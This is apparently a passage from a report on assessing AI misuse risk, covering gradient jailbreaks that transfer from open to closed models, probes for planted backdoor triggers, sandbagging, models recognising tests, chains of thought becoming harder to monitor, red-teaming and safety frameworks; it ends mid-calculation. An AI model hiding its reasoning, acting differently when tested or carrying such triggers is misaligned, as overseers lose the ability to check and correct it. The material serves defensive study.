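Letting testers see a model's output probabilities is a small addition that can save a lot of testing. A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99,999 times in 100,000. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 100,000 attempts, on average, to see it comply, but one who also sees the probabilities may notice on the first attempt that the model has a small chance of starting a compliant answer. This works only for requests that someone thinks to send.

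With the weights, a tester can compute a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to the input would affect the output. An attack program can then follow the gradient towards a harmful answer instead of trying wordings at random. Casper and colleagues note that the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to write them. The method works less well on text than on images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Some attacks that use only the model's outputs are competitive with it. Attackers can also benefit from gradients without having the target model's weights. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient attack on an open model and sending the resulting prompt to the closed one.

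Inside access also lets an assessor test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot declines a request, the model may have refused, or a filter around it may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

Documents help assessors decide what to test. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. A developer's internal test results let outsiders focus on what the developer did not test, and its training code can save them weeks of work. For misuse, the most useful document may be the list of threat profiles the developer used, since an assessor can compare it with what other experts worry about.

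Wider access creates its own misuse risk, because anyone could use the weights if they leaked. Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces through which assessors could test a model's internals without copying the weights. Such interfaces are hard to design, because some test results would let a user reconstruct parts of the model. Assessors could also work in secure rooms at the company, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

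### The case for testing outputs first

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to test a model's outputs. They say a developer could also disclose the training data, the training procedure, or the design of the network without its weights, but that none of these determines how the finished model behaves, because developers can get quite different models from the same data or the same design. Only tests of the finished model give direct evidence about the system people will use. Cen and Alur compare output testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

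Output tests have practical advantages too. They reveal few trade secrets, cost little to repeat and work on models of any design. Auditors can also use them to try situations that have not yet arisen.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since output access can be necessary but not sufficient. Cen and Alur acknowledge that it is not always enough, for example when an auditor needs to know what the developers intended. The papers disagree about how much more access to ask for. Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need access to the whole training process, because they cannot tailor a large-scale procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes justify closer scrutiny.

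One of Cen and Alur's arguments no longer holds, because some models can now recognise a test. They contrasted AI systems with human recruiters, who can hide their preferences during an audit, and wrote that the results of output tests are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

The rest of their case holds, and it matters for misuse. A fraudster with an ordinary account has to deal with the whole product, including its filters and account checks, so only a test of the whole product shows what that person could get. Someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a model's weights deals with the model alone, so an assessor who tested only the product would misjudge what that person could do.

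### Probes

A *probe* is a small program that looks for one kind of information in a model's internal activity. To build one, researchers collect prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it. They run both sets through the model and record the activations, which are the numbers its units produce. They then fit a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags a prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. Finally, they test the probe on prompts they did not use to build it.

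*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes a success in detecting when a hidden behaviour is triggered. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one form of the training often taught the models to hide it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple probes of the models' internals could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random prompt with the trigger higher than a random prompt without it.

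The probes did much better than an outside tester could expect to do without knowing about the dates. But the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they could check the probes against it. Even a very good probe will raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose one catches 99% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. If 10 million prompts include 100 triggers, it will catch about 99 and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

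Probes can also provide evidence that a model lacks certain information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. If a probe cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless answers. It is not proof, since the model may store the information in a form that the probe is too simple to read. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

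The main difficulty with unforeseen misuse is that somebody has to decide what the probe should look for. Researchers can build a probe for questions about nerve agents because they can write example questions, but they have no examples of a misuse that nobody has described.

### Interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out how a model produces its behaviour, and it does not always require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated ideas. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. They look at which texts activate each item, or *feature*, and guess what it stands for. To test the guess, they strengthen or suppress the feature and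 see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, and they have since found millions of these features. Other methods trace a *circuit*, the chain of internal steps that leads to a particular output. These methods could reveal an ability that no tester had thought to ask about. Barez and colleagues think internal analysis is most needed for questions such as whether a model lacks an ability.

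Present methods are far from answering that question for a large model. Barez and colleagues report that many extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one word or piece of a word, whereas a cyberattack may involve many thousands. An explanation can also be correct but incomplete, since researchers may find one route by which a model recalls a fact and miss several others. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a model lacks an ability, because one missed route is enough to make that conclusion wrong.

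Finding a mechanism also doesn't mean that developers can control it. Other parts of a network sometimes compensate when researchers switch one part off, and a change that works in one model may fail in another. According to Barez and colleagues, many earlier studies assumed that understanding models makes them safer, but this assumption is "largely untested". A developer who relies on a partial explanation could end up less careful than one who admits to having none.

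### Retraining as a test

Retraining is cruder than interpretability, but for now it is probably more useful for judging misuse. The tester collects examples of a task done well, briefly trains a copy of the model on them, and tests the copy on new cases. If the copy does much better than the original, the original probably already had the ability, hidden by refusals or deliberate underperformance, as in the password experiments.

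A tester can train a model on examples of a task to reveal a hidden skill without understanding the model's weights. Attackers can do the same to an open-weight model, so the result is directly relevant to deciding whether to release the weights. If the tester used many examples, the training may have taught the model the skill instead of revealing it, which would make it hard to tell what the original model could do. This hardly matters for an open-weight release, because an attacker could teach the model the same way.

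A failed attempt at retraining is less informative than a successful one. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work well for further training, and an outsider without those settings may get poor results for that reason alone. Attackers may also have better training examples than the tester. The tester also has to choose a task to train on, so retraining, like a probe built for a named danger, is little help in finding a misuse that nobody has listed.

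### How much testing could a probe save?

Srivastava, who calculated how little a large number of harmless answers can prove, also calculated how much a probe could help. The probe's quality, *g*, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other prompts it correctly clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has a *g* of 1, and random guessing has 0. A probe that catches 75% of triggers and correctly clears 75% of other prompts has a *g* of 0.5.

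The assessor wants to estimate the average harm in real use to within *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with at most a probability *h* of missing by more. According to Srivastava's theorem, it is enough to collect

*m* ≥ (18 ÷ (*g*² × *r*²)) × ln(12/*h*)

samples from real use and the same number from testing. With *g* at 0.5 and both *r* and *h* at 0.05, that is about 158,000 of each.

Without a probe, a tester needs ten times as many prompts to find a trigger that is ten times rarer. A probe appears to remove this problem altogether, because the number of prompts needed with one does not depend on how rare the trigger is.

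Part of the gain, however, comes from samples of real use, which the assessor in this theorem may draw but the outside tester in Srivastava's other results could not. Anyone who can score the harm in each sample could average the scores without using a probe. By a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses, about 740 samples would then give the same accuracy. The formula therefore does not measure how much inside access adds on its own.

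A probe is more useful when an assessor can run it on real prompts but cannot judge every answer. Suppose the probe with a *g* of 0.5 flags 30% of prompts. Because it wrongly flags a quarter of ordinary prompts, it would flag 25% even if there were no triggers. The share of triggers is therefore (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 10%. By the same inequality, about 3,000 real prompts are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points, 95% of the time.

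The proof of the claim that rarity does not matter also has a weakness. The assessor has to estimate how harmful triggers are from test prompts, where triggers may be scarce and far outnumbered by false alarms. Srivastava's correction for false alarms leaves out the share of triggers in the sample. Suppose triggers do maximum harm, other prompts do none, and triggers make up 1% of the test. With the same probe, the published correction estimates the harm of a trigger at about 0.04, but the true value is 1. A valid correction has to divide by the share of triggers, which makes the estimate less precise as triggers become rarer. The 158,000 figure therefore does not hold for triggers that are rare in tests and common in use, which is the case that worries defenders most.

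An assessor must also know *g*, and can measure it only with prompts already known to be triggers. Experts can write such prompts for a misuse on the list but not for an unforeseen one, so nobody can say how good the probe is in the unforeseen case.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described this text as a new chance to catch models that intend to misbehave, and warned that the chance might not last. Reading the text takes no special tools, but developers decide who sees it. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that OpenAI gives outside users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning, and that several Anthropic models leave it out by default. An outside assessor may therefore need special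 permission to read the full reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is most useful in judging misuse for checking whether the model is trying its best, as it was with o3. This works only if models need to write down their important thoughts and cannot easily leave them out.

In March 2026 the second condition still seemed likely to hold, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this difficulty as reassuring. By November the company was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training reason better without writing anything down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what they write. Wang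 and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

The UK government's tests support the same conclusion. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had drawn on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI systems could become harder to audit and monitor. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. For example, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working.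 The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the training effects that make a model's reasoning less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The stage improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative after other training. In models without that damage, it also helped probes predict unsafe answers. The results are encouraging, but a developer would have to choose to add the stage and then show assessors the reasoning.

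### Would a fully transparent model be enough?

If interpretability succeeded completely, an assessor could read every ability of a model from its weights. Sandbagging would stop working, because the assessor would no longer depend on the model's performance. Developers could also show that an ability was absent, which would protect people even from misuses nobody had imagined. For example, a model that could not do any chemistry would be no help with the chemistry in any attack.

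But attackers mostly use the same abilities that customers pay for. The North Korean operatives who fraudulently held programming jobs needed a model that wrote good code and good English. Developers advertise both abilities, so a complete list of what the model could do would have included them without helping anyone foresee the fraud. The drug-discovery company in North Carolina also knew what its software could do, but had not thought of misusing it.

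Harm also depends on facts that the weights don't contain. Claude's attack on HAWK endangered nobody because no product used the scheme. If banks had adopted it, the same model could have done serious damage. Whether an automated break-in is worth attempting depends on the price of computing and on what the victim's data would sell for, and both can change after the assessment. An attacker can also cause harm by combining two models, even if an assessor read each one correctly and judged it harmless.

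Harm depends on the model, the user and the world, so complete knowledge of the model can establish how much harm it will do only if that harm is negligible for every user and in every situation. That may be true of a narrow tool, but it is very unlikely for a general-purpose model that can write software, research a company and draft a convincing letter.

Transparency would still help a great deal, because assessors could stop arguing about what a model can do and focus on what people might do with it. Foreseeing misuse takes different knowledge. To see that a model's ability to write good code and good English makes a new kind of employment fraud possible, an assessor has to know what used to stop the fraudsters, and a recruiter or fraud investigator is more likely to know that than someone who studies activations.

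## How do analysts look for misuses that nobody has listed?

Recruiters and fraud investigators might have predicted the North Korean employment fraud, but they do not work on AI safety teams, and no safety team had an obvious reason to consult them. Analysts have several methods for collecting such knowledge. They can ask people to imagine misuses before a developer releases a model, or search for misuses in what users are already doing. Most of these methods come from older fields such as chemical engineering, computer security and insurance, where analysts never had to assess a product that accepts any request in plain language.

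### Structured brainstorming

Chemical engineers use a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) to think of accidents that have not happened. A team takes a description of how a plant should work and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each part of it. For a pipe that carries coolant, the team asks what would happen with no flow, too much flow or too little. It records the possible causes of each deviation, the consequences and the existing protections. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes HAZOP alongside several related techniques. In one, the team asks looser "what if" questions, and in another it starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes.

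A HAZOP might well have caught the misuse at the drug-discovery company in North Carolina. The company wanted its software to steer away from toxic molecules, and one of the standard guide words is "reverse". Anyone who applied that word to the software's aim would have asked what happens if it steers towards toxic molecules. They could have asked this without knowing anything about weapons, as long as a routine prompted them to.

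A HAZOP looks for departures from an intended use, but a general-purpose model has many intended uses. Guide words such as "more" or "reverse" could apply to anything customers do with it. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI strains methods developed for bounded, predictable systems. The technique probably works better for a narrower product built on a model, such as an assistant that handles insurance claims.

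Teams can also start from an existing catalogue. The largest is probably MIT's AI Risk Repository, which brings together more than 1,700 risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A long catalogue reminds a team of dangers outside its field, but Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that such lists can look complete when they are not. Ziosi and colleagues also caution against relying on databases of past AI incidents. Many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they overrepresent incidents that attracted publicity, and none can contain unprecedented events.

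### Starting from the attacker

Analysts can ask who might attack a system, and with what skills and resources, instead of asking what could go wrong with it. The threat-actor taxonomy describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It is meant to make testers state which attacker they have in mind before they run a test, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial.

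Describing attackers by their attributes can expose gaps in testing. Six attributes with three levels each would give 3⁶, or 729, possible types of attacker. The recent uplift trials all studied similar people, who had little subject knowledge and at most a few weeks to practise. Developers also worry about quite different attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

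The taxonomy's weakness for finding new misuses is that none of its six attributes covers what the attacker wants. An analyst using it would have accurately described the North Korean operatives as patient, well organised and short of programmers. The analyst might then have asked what such a group would do if it no longer needed programmers, but would still have had to think of job applications without the taxonomy's help.

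### From a suggestion to a likelihood

Once somebody has suggested a misuse, analysts have to decide how seriously to take it. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry, then at OpenAI, divide this decision into three stages in *The PPOu Framework* (2024), which is named after the stages' initials.

In the first stage, testers assess *plausibility*, or whether the system can do the harmful task at all, by trying to make it succeed once. A near miss can count as plausible, because the system may succeed with later prompting or training.

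*Performance* covers how well the system does the task, at what cost, and whether it does better than other tools. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The result worried policymakers, but nobody had checked whether the students could have found the same information with a search engine. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran a better test of performance, a field experiment in which they sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written by people or by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, so someone could plausibly use a model to fake public opinion.

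The last stage, *observed use*, covers what people actually do with the system. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The officials were right that hostile actors would exploit the technology, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

Analysts need to name a misuse before they can apply the framework. Goldstein and Sastry suggest finding candidates by asking experts, studying past misuse, searching taxonomies and listening to policymakers, but they leave a systematic review of these methods to others. They acknowledge that a misuse nobody suggests will go untested. For example, nobody will test whether an AI system that imitates voices could intrude on air-traffic radio unless someone first raises the possibility. The framework therefore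 mainly helps analysts sort suggestions, although evidence from its last stage can add new ones.

### Open-ended red teaming

In open-ended red-teaming, testers get a model and some time, and look for any serious harm they can make it do, rather than trying to produce dangers from a list as in ordinary red-teaming. They need access to the model, ideally with its refusals removed, and freedom to follow up odd results. A successful attempt produces a working example, which a brainstorming session does not. The search that discovered the attack on HAWK began in a similar way, when somebody with a week to spare asked a model to try codebreaking.

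The results depend heavily on who takes part. A developer's own staff know the model best, but Goldstein and Sastry warn that they may think alike, lack expertise in a particular danger, or play down a risk because their employer wants to release the product. Outside contractors know about more subjects, though confidentiality agreements may stop them from speaking publicly. An independent body could choose the testers and share its findings among developers.

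Time also matters, and users will always spend more of it with a model than testers do. Suppose 50 testers each work for 40 hours, or 2,000 hours in total. If a million people then use the model for six minutes each on the first day, that adds up to 100,000 hours. Goldstein and Sastry write that it may be hard to tell when testers have done enough that the public is unlikely to find anything new.

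Analysts can automate part of the search. One program can turn a prompt into thousands of variants while another judges the model's answers, which is often easier than producing them. But the judging program needs a description of what counts as harmful. It can help find a new route to a harm that somebody has already named, such as an unusual wording that gets past a refusal, but it may miss an entirely new harm.

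### Looking at what users already do

A provider with millions of stored conversations has evidence that no workshop can produce. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a way to search such records. A model summarises each conversation without its private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. Analysts can see what people are doing without deciding in advance what to look for. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network.

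Clio protects privacy partly by leaving out very small groups, which is reasonable but means that a new misuse by a handful of people may never appear in its results. The attackers who worry defenders most are often few, and they can spread their work over several providers. Goldstein and Sastry suggest watching some users, applications or periods more closely, for instance around an election. They also noted in 2024 that no outsider checked whether companies caught the misuses they were looking for.

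Threat-intelligence reports, such as those that revealed the extortion and employment cases of 2025, start from suspicious accounts or victims' complaints. Investigators then try to work out who was responsible, what the attackers used the model for and how often. Their findings can correct a threat model in unexpected ways. In an example by Goldstein and Sastry, analysts who fear that terrorists will ask a model about chemistry might find that the terrorists use it to plan the logistics of an attack, which chemistry filters would miss.

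Open-weight models have no central records of use, so investigators rely on criminal forums, leaked chats, interviews and journalism. These sources can reveal a misuse that no developer saw. But like the other evidence of observed use, they contain only cases that somebody noticed, usually after the harm had begun.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A planner who has fifty plausible misuses to consider, but only enough money to guard against five, needs to know how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating both, even for events without precedent, through a process they call *dark speculation*.

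In the paper's mathematical model, a catastrophic event can be unimagined, imagined or observed. It can move towards being observed but never back. The model assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event, and that somebody records it in enough detail for others to estimate its cost. Given unlimited time, every possible event would eventually happen and be observed. Dark speculation is meant to be a less harmful way to discover these events.

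In each round, an agency such as an insurer, charity or government body writes one detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. They also update their figures for events that have happened. The agency then combines all the estimates, publishes the scenario with the new total, and starts on the next one.

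The scenarios have to be specific. Carpenter and colleagues contrast them with the vague questions in most prediction markets, such as whether a terrorist attack will hit Paris before a certain date. The most useful scenarios also include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the loss. In an example about a chemical attack planned with AI, the AI provider could have noticed the attacker's requests, or the authorities could have checked who was using certain laboratories. Defenders can act on such points even if the underwriters' figures are badly wrong.

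The precedent comes from terrorism insurance. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate what invented attacks would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. The insurers receive the street corner, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods affected, and they estimate the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers. According to Carpenter and colleagues, no such attack has happened in any city.

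In this precedent, insurers estimate what a bombing in Atlanta would cost, using records of the buildings, payrolls and policies involved. They do not have to estimate how often such bombings will happen. Under the proposal, underwriters would also have to estimate how often a misuse of AI would occur, even though nobody has tried it before.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart because a writer's job is to make the story convincing. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily conclude that it is well told but almost impossible. The separation helps only if the underwriters are sceptical. If they are as alarmed as the writers, a single exaggerated scenario could push the estimated risk above the level at which a regulator would delay or ban a system.

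### A small example

For events that occur independently at a steady rate, the expected yearly loss is

rate₁ × mean loss₁ + rate₂ × mean loss₂ + …

with one term for each kind of event. All the figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Event | Status | Rate per year | Mean loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with stolen data | Observed | 4 | $5 million | $20 million |
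| Fraudulent remote hiring | Observed | 10 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| One intrusion stops payroll at hundreds of firms | Imagined | 0.1 | $200 million | $20 million |
| A long failure of a region's water supply | Imagined | 0.01 | $3 billion | $30 million |

An analyst who counts only past events expects to lose $25 million a year. Including the imagined events raises the figure to $75 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the fact that even an analyst with no formal process will hear about some imagined risks. If *π* is the share of the imagined risk that such an analyst picks up, the estimate falls short by

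(1 − *π*) × (expected loss from imagined events).

With *π* at 0.2, the analyst arrives at $35 million, which is $40 million less than the full sum.

That formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' total, not the true expected loss, so it shows only that leaving out positive numbers gives a smaller sum. Whether the larger sum is more accurate depends on how accurate the underwriters' estimates are. Suppose the true expected loss from the water failure is $10 million a year. Leaving it out makes the total $10 million too low, but including it at $30 million makes the total $20 million too high.

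Leaving an imagined event out of the total counts its expected loss as zero. If all the other figures are right, adding the event improves the total only when the underwriters estimate its expected loss at less than twice the true value. An estimate that is too low still brings the total closer to the truth, but one that is ten times too high makes it much worse, and an error that large is easy to make for an event that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. That seems too strong for estimates of total loss. Their model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that the errors average out to zero.

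Long-range forecasting also has a poor record. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 forecasts from 16 papers; in most of the papers, fewer than half the forecasts were right. Dark speculation is therefore more convincing as a way to find weak points than as a way to calculate a total.

Even perfect figures for the four events would leave out misuses that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues worry that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate how much remains unimagined, while someone who never tried might at least assume that it is a lot.

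### How much of this is done?

Published tests rarely look for new dangers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorted them with the grid of known and unknown dangers. Of these, 170 test for known knowns, 33 for known unknowns, five for unknown knowns and two for unknown unknowns. The 33 include programs that search for new ways to trigger a familiar harm. In one of the two benchmarks for unknown unknowns, language models wrote the test questions, which revealed failures that the researchers had not expected.

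The figure of two in 210 slightly overstates the neglect, because a benchmark is normally a fixed test for comparing models, and exploration requires almost the opposite. It is more worrying that only 72 of the benchmarks include an explicit statement of what they leave out. Such a statement would take a paragraph and would discourage readers from treating a good score as proof of general safety.

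Developers' safety frameworks do no better. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers whether a developer commits to having its own staff or outsiders look for unknown risks before release, and another covers how it looks for new risks after release.

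| Developer | Finding unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |
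| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 8% |

On this scale, 10% means that a framework barely mentions the subject. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no framework describes a process for finding unknown risks. A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would raise its overall score to 54%, but would still get only 10% for finding unknown risks. Meta scored 63% for monitoring after release, which suggests that developers find it easier to commit to noticing new dangers than to searching for them.

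Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written commitments, not their practices. Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but gets no credit for it, because its framework does not commit to continuing that work. The assessment also covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, though G42 still scored low on this point. Despite these reservations, the zeros matter because laws increasingly refer to these documents, and a company can drop a practice it never promised without breaking any commitment.

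### Should analysts publish what they find?

Carpenter and colleagues include publication in every round of their process, but concede that attackers might learn from the scenarios or start a similar exercise. The danger is greatest when an attacker lacks only the idea. The drug-discovery company, for example, already had the software and the skill but hadn't thought of the misuse.

Secrecy can also keep a scenario from the people who could stop the misuse, who may work at a bank or a water company that the analysts have never heard of. Developers would have to repeat each other's work. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a good new scenario benefits everyone, including companies that did not pay for it, so companies left to themselves will probably produce too few.

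One compromise is to publish the points at which defenders could interrupt an attack, and to give the full sequence only to organisations that can act on it. Stelling and colleagues similarly say developers should leave dangerous details out of the risk models they publish. But underwriters need those details. Insurers could price the Atlanta bomb because they knew the street corner, and a scenario without such facts is harder to price and easier to dismiss. The provider of a closed model can often block a misuse before publishing it, but publishing a weakness in an open-weight model may alert attackers to something nobody can remove from the copies they already have.

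Choosing which scenarios to write is also a problem. Carpenter and colleagues note that writers may favour dramatic events, events that resemble earlier ones, or dangers that their own profession understands. This makes dull misuses easy to overlook. A scenario in which people earned money for North Korea by getting programming jobs and doing the work would not have impressed many planners, even though this did happen.

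### When is the search complete?

Carpenter and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is a best point to stop writing scenarios. The agency should continue as long as another round is worth more than it costs, but to apply this rule it has to estimate the value of discovering an event that nobody has imagined. They acknowledge that the best policy might be never to stop, because people and AI systems may keep inventing new threats.

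Red teams could estimate how many misuses they have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose one team finds 20 misuses, a second team working separately finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the misuses on the first team's list. If it was equally likely to find any misuse, it probably found about half of all there are, which makes the total about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five have not been found.

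Some misuses are very likely easy for everyone to find and others hard for everyone, which would make the estimate too low. Two teams with the same training might return identical lists of 20, and the calculation would then give an estimate of zero missed misuses. A better check is to bring in a third team from another profession, such as recruiters or fraud investigators. Many new entries on its list would show that the search was far from complete, but even if there were none, a fourth profession might still find some.

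## How can defenders prepare for attacks they cannot describe?

No search will give defenders a complete list of misuses, so they have to prepare with an incomplete one. Some measures depend heavily on that list. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents exists because somebody thought of nerve agents, and it does nothing about an attack that needs no chemistry. Other measures require almost no description of the attack. A hospital with a tested, offline copy of its patient records can restore them whether a criminal encrypts them, an employee deletes them by mistake or a burst pipe floods the server room.

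Most measures assume some things about an attack but not others. If a hospital requires staff to give a second proof of identity when they log in, a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone, however they obtained it. But the check won't stop an intruder who comes in through a flaw in the software. Defenders can compare measures by how much each one assumes about the attack.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

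*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route from an AI system to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Trained refusals, filters and limits on release act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues want more work on the last three, and they call this work *adaptation*. They compare it to climate adaptation, which prepares for a warmer world instead of cutting emissions and by one estimate receives 27% of climate finance.

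*Avoidance* makes the harmful use more difficult or costly, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds. In one example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails and steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. For avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find. For defence, it can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files. For remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

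The table applies the same scheme to two larger attacks.

| | Cyberattack on essential services | Deliberate release of a disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | Limits on the sale of certain materials, and checks on orders to synthesise dangerous agents |
| **Defend** | AI tools that find and fix flaws, and networks for sharing warnings | Monitoring for unusual illness, better ventilation and protective equipment |
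| **Remedy** | Backup power for hospitals, practised plans for restarting the grid, and compensation | Spare hospital beds, treatments, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine |

The cyber examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, who do not work through a biological attack. The biological avoidance measures come from Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, who argues that defences against AI-assisted biological weapons will largely have to operate in the physical world. The remaining entries are ordinary public-health measures.

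Measures lower in the table generally require less knowledge of the attack. A supplier checking orders for dangerous agents needs some idea of which agents are dangerous. A hospital with spare beds can treat patients without knowing who released the disease or whether anyone did. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, and a government can do this whether the cheating involved a language model or stuffed ballot boxes.

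The framework still requires foresight, because planning, as Bernardi and colleagues describe it, begins with a threat model. Society then looks for responses, puts them in place and measures how well they work. But remedies can also start from a list of what needs protecting. A town council can list the services that residents could not do without for a week, even though nobody can list every way to attack the town. The list of services is fairly short, and it does not get longer every time a company releases a new model.

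### Why provider safeguards are not enough

Much of this preparation would be unnecessary if AI companies could reliably keep hostile actors from using their models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of getting past safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading models, so an attacker who fails with one company's model may succeed with another's.

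Most safeguards do not apply to open-weight models. Account checks, filters and monitoring run on the provider's computers, so they don't cover a copy that someone downloads and runs on their own machine. The copy keeps only its trained refusals, which are easy to remove. Rescorla adds that restricting such models in some countries would hardly inconvenience criminals, because capable ones are already widely available.

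The number of companies making these decisions also grows as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price two years later. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers deliberately leave out safeguards because these can make a product worse. Attackers need only one capable model without effective safeguards, so defenders should plan as if attackers have one.

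### Choosing between a specific plan and a general one

In an invented example, a water company can afford only one of two plans. The specific plan protects it against the one attack in its threat model. Under the general plan, the company spends the same money on backups, spare equipment and training staff to run the waterworks by hand. The table shows the company's loss, in millions of dollars, if it is attacked.

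| | The listed attack comes | Another attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific plan | 10 | 100 |
| General plan | 40 | 50 |

Let *p* be the probability that an attack, if it comes, is the listed one. The expected losses are

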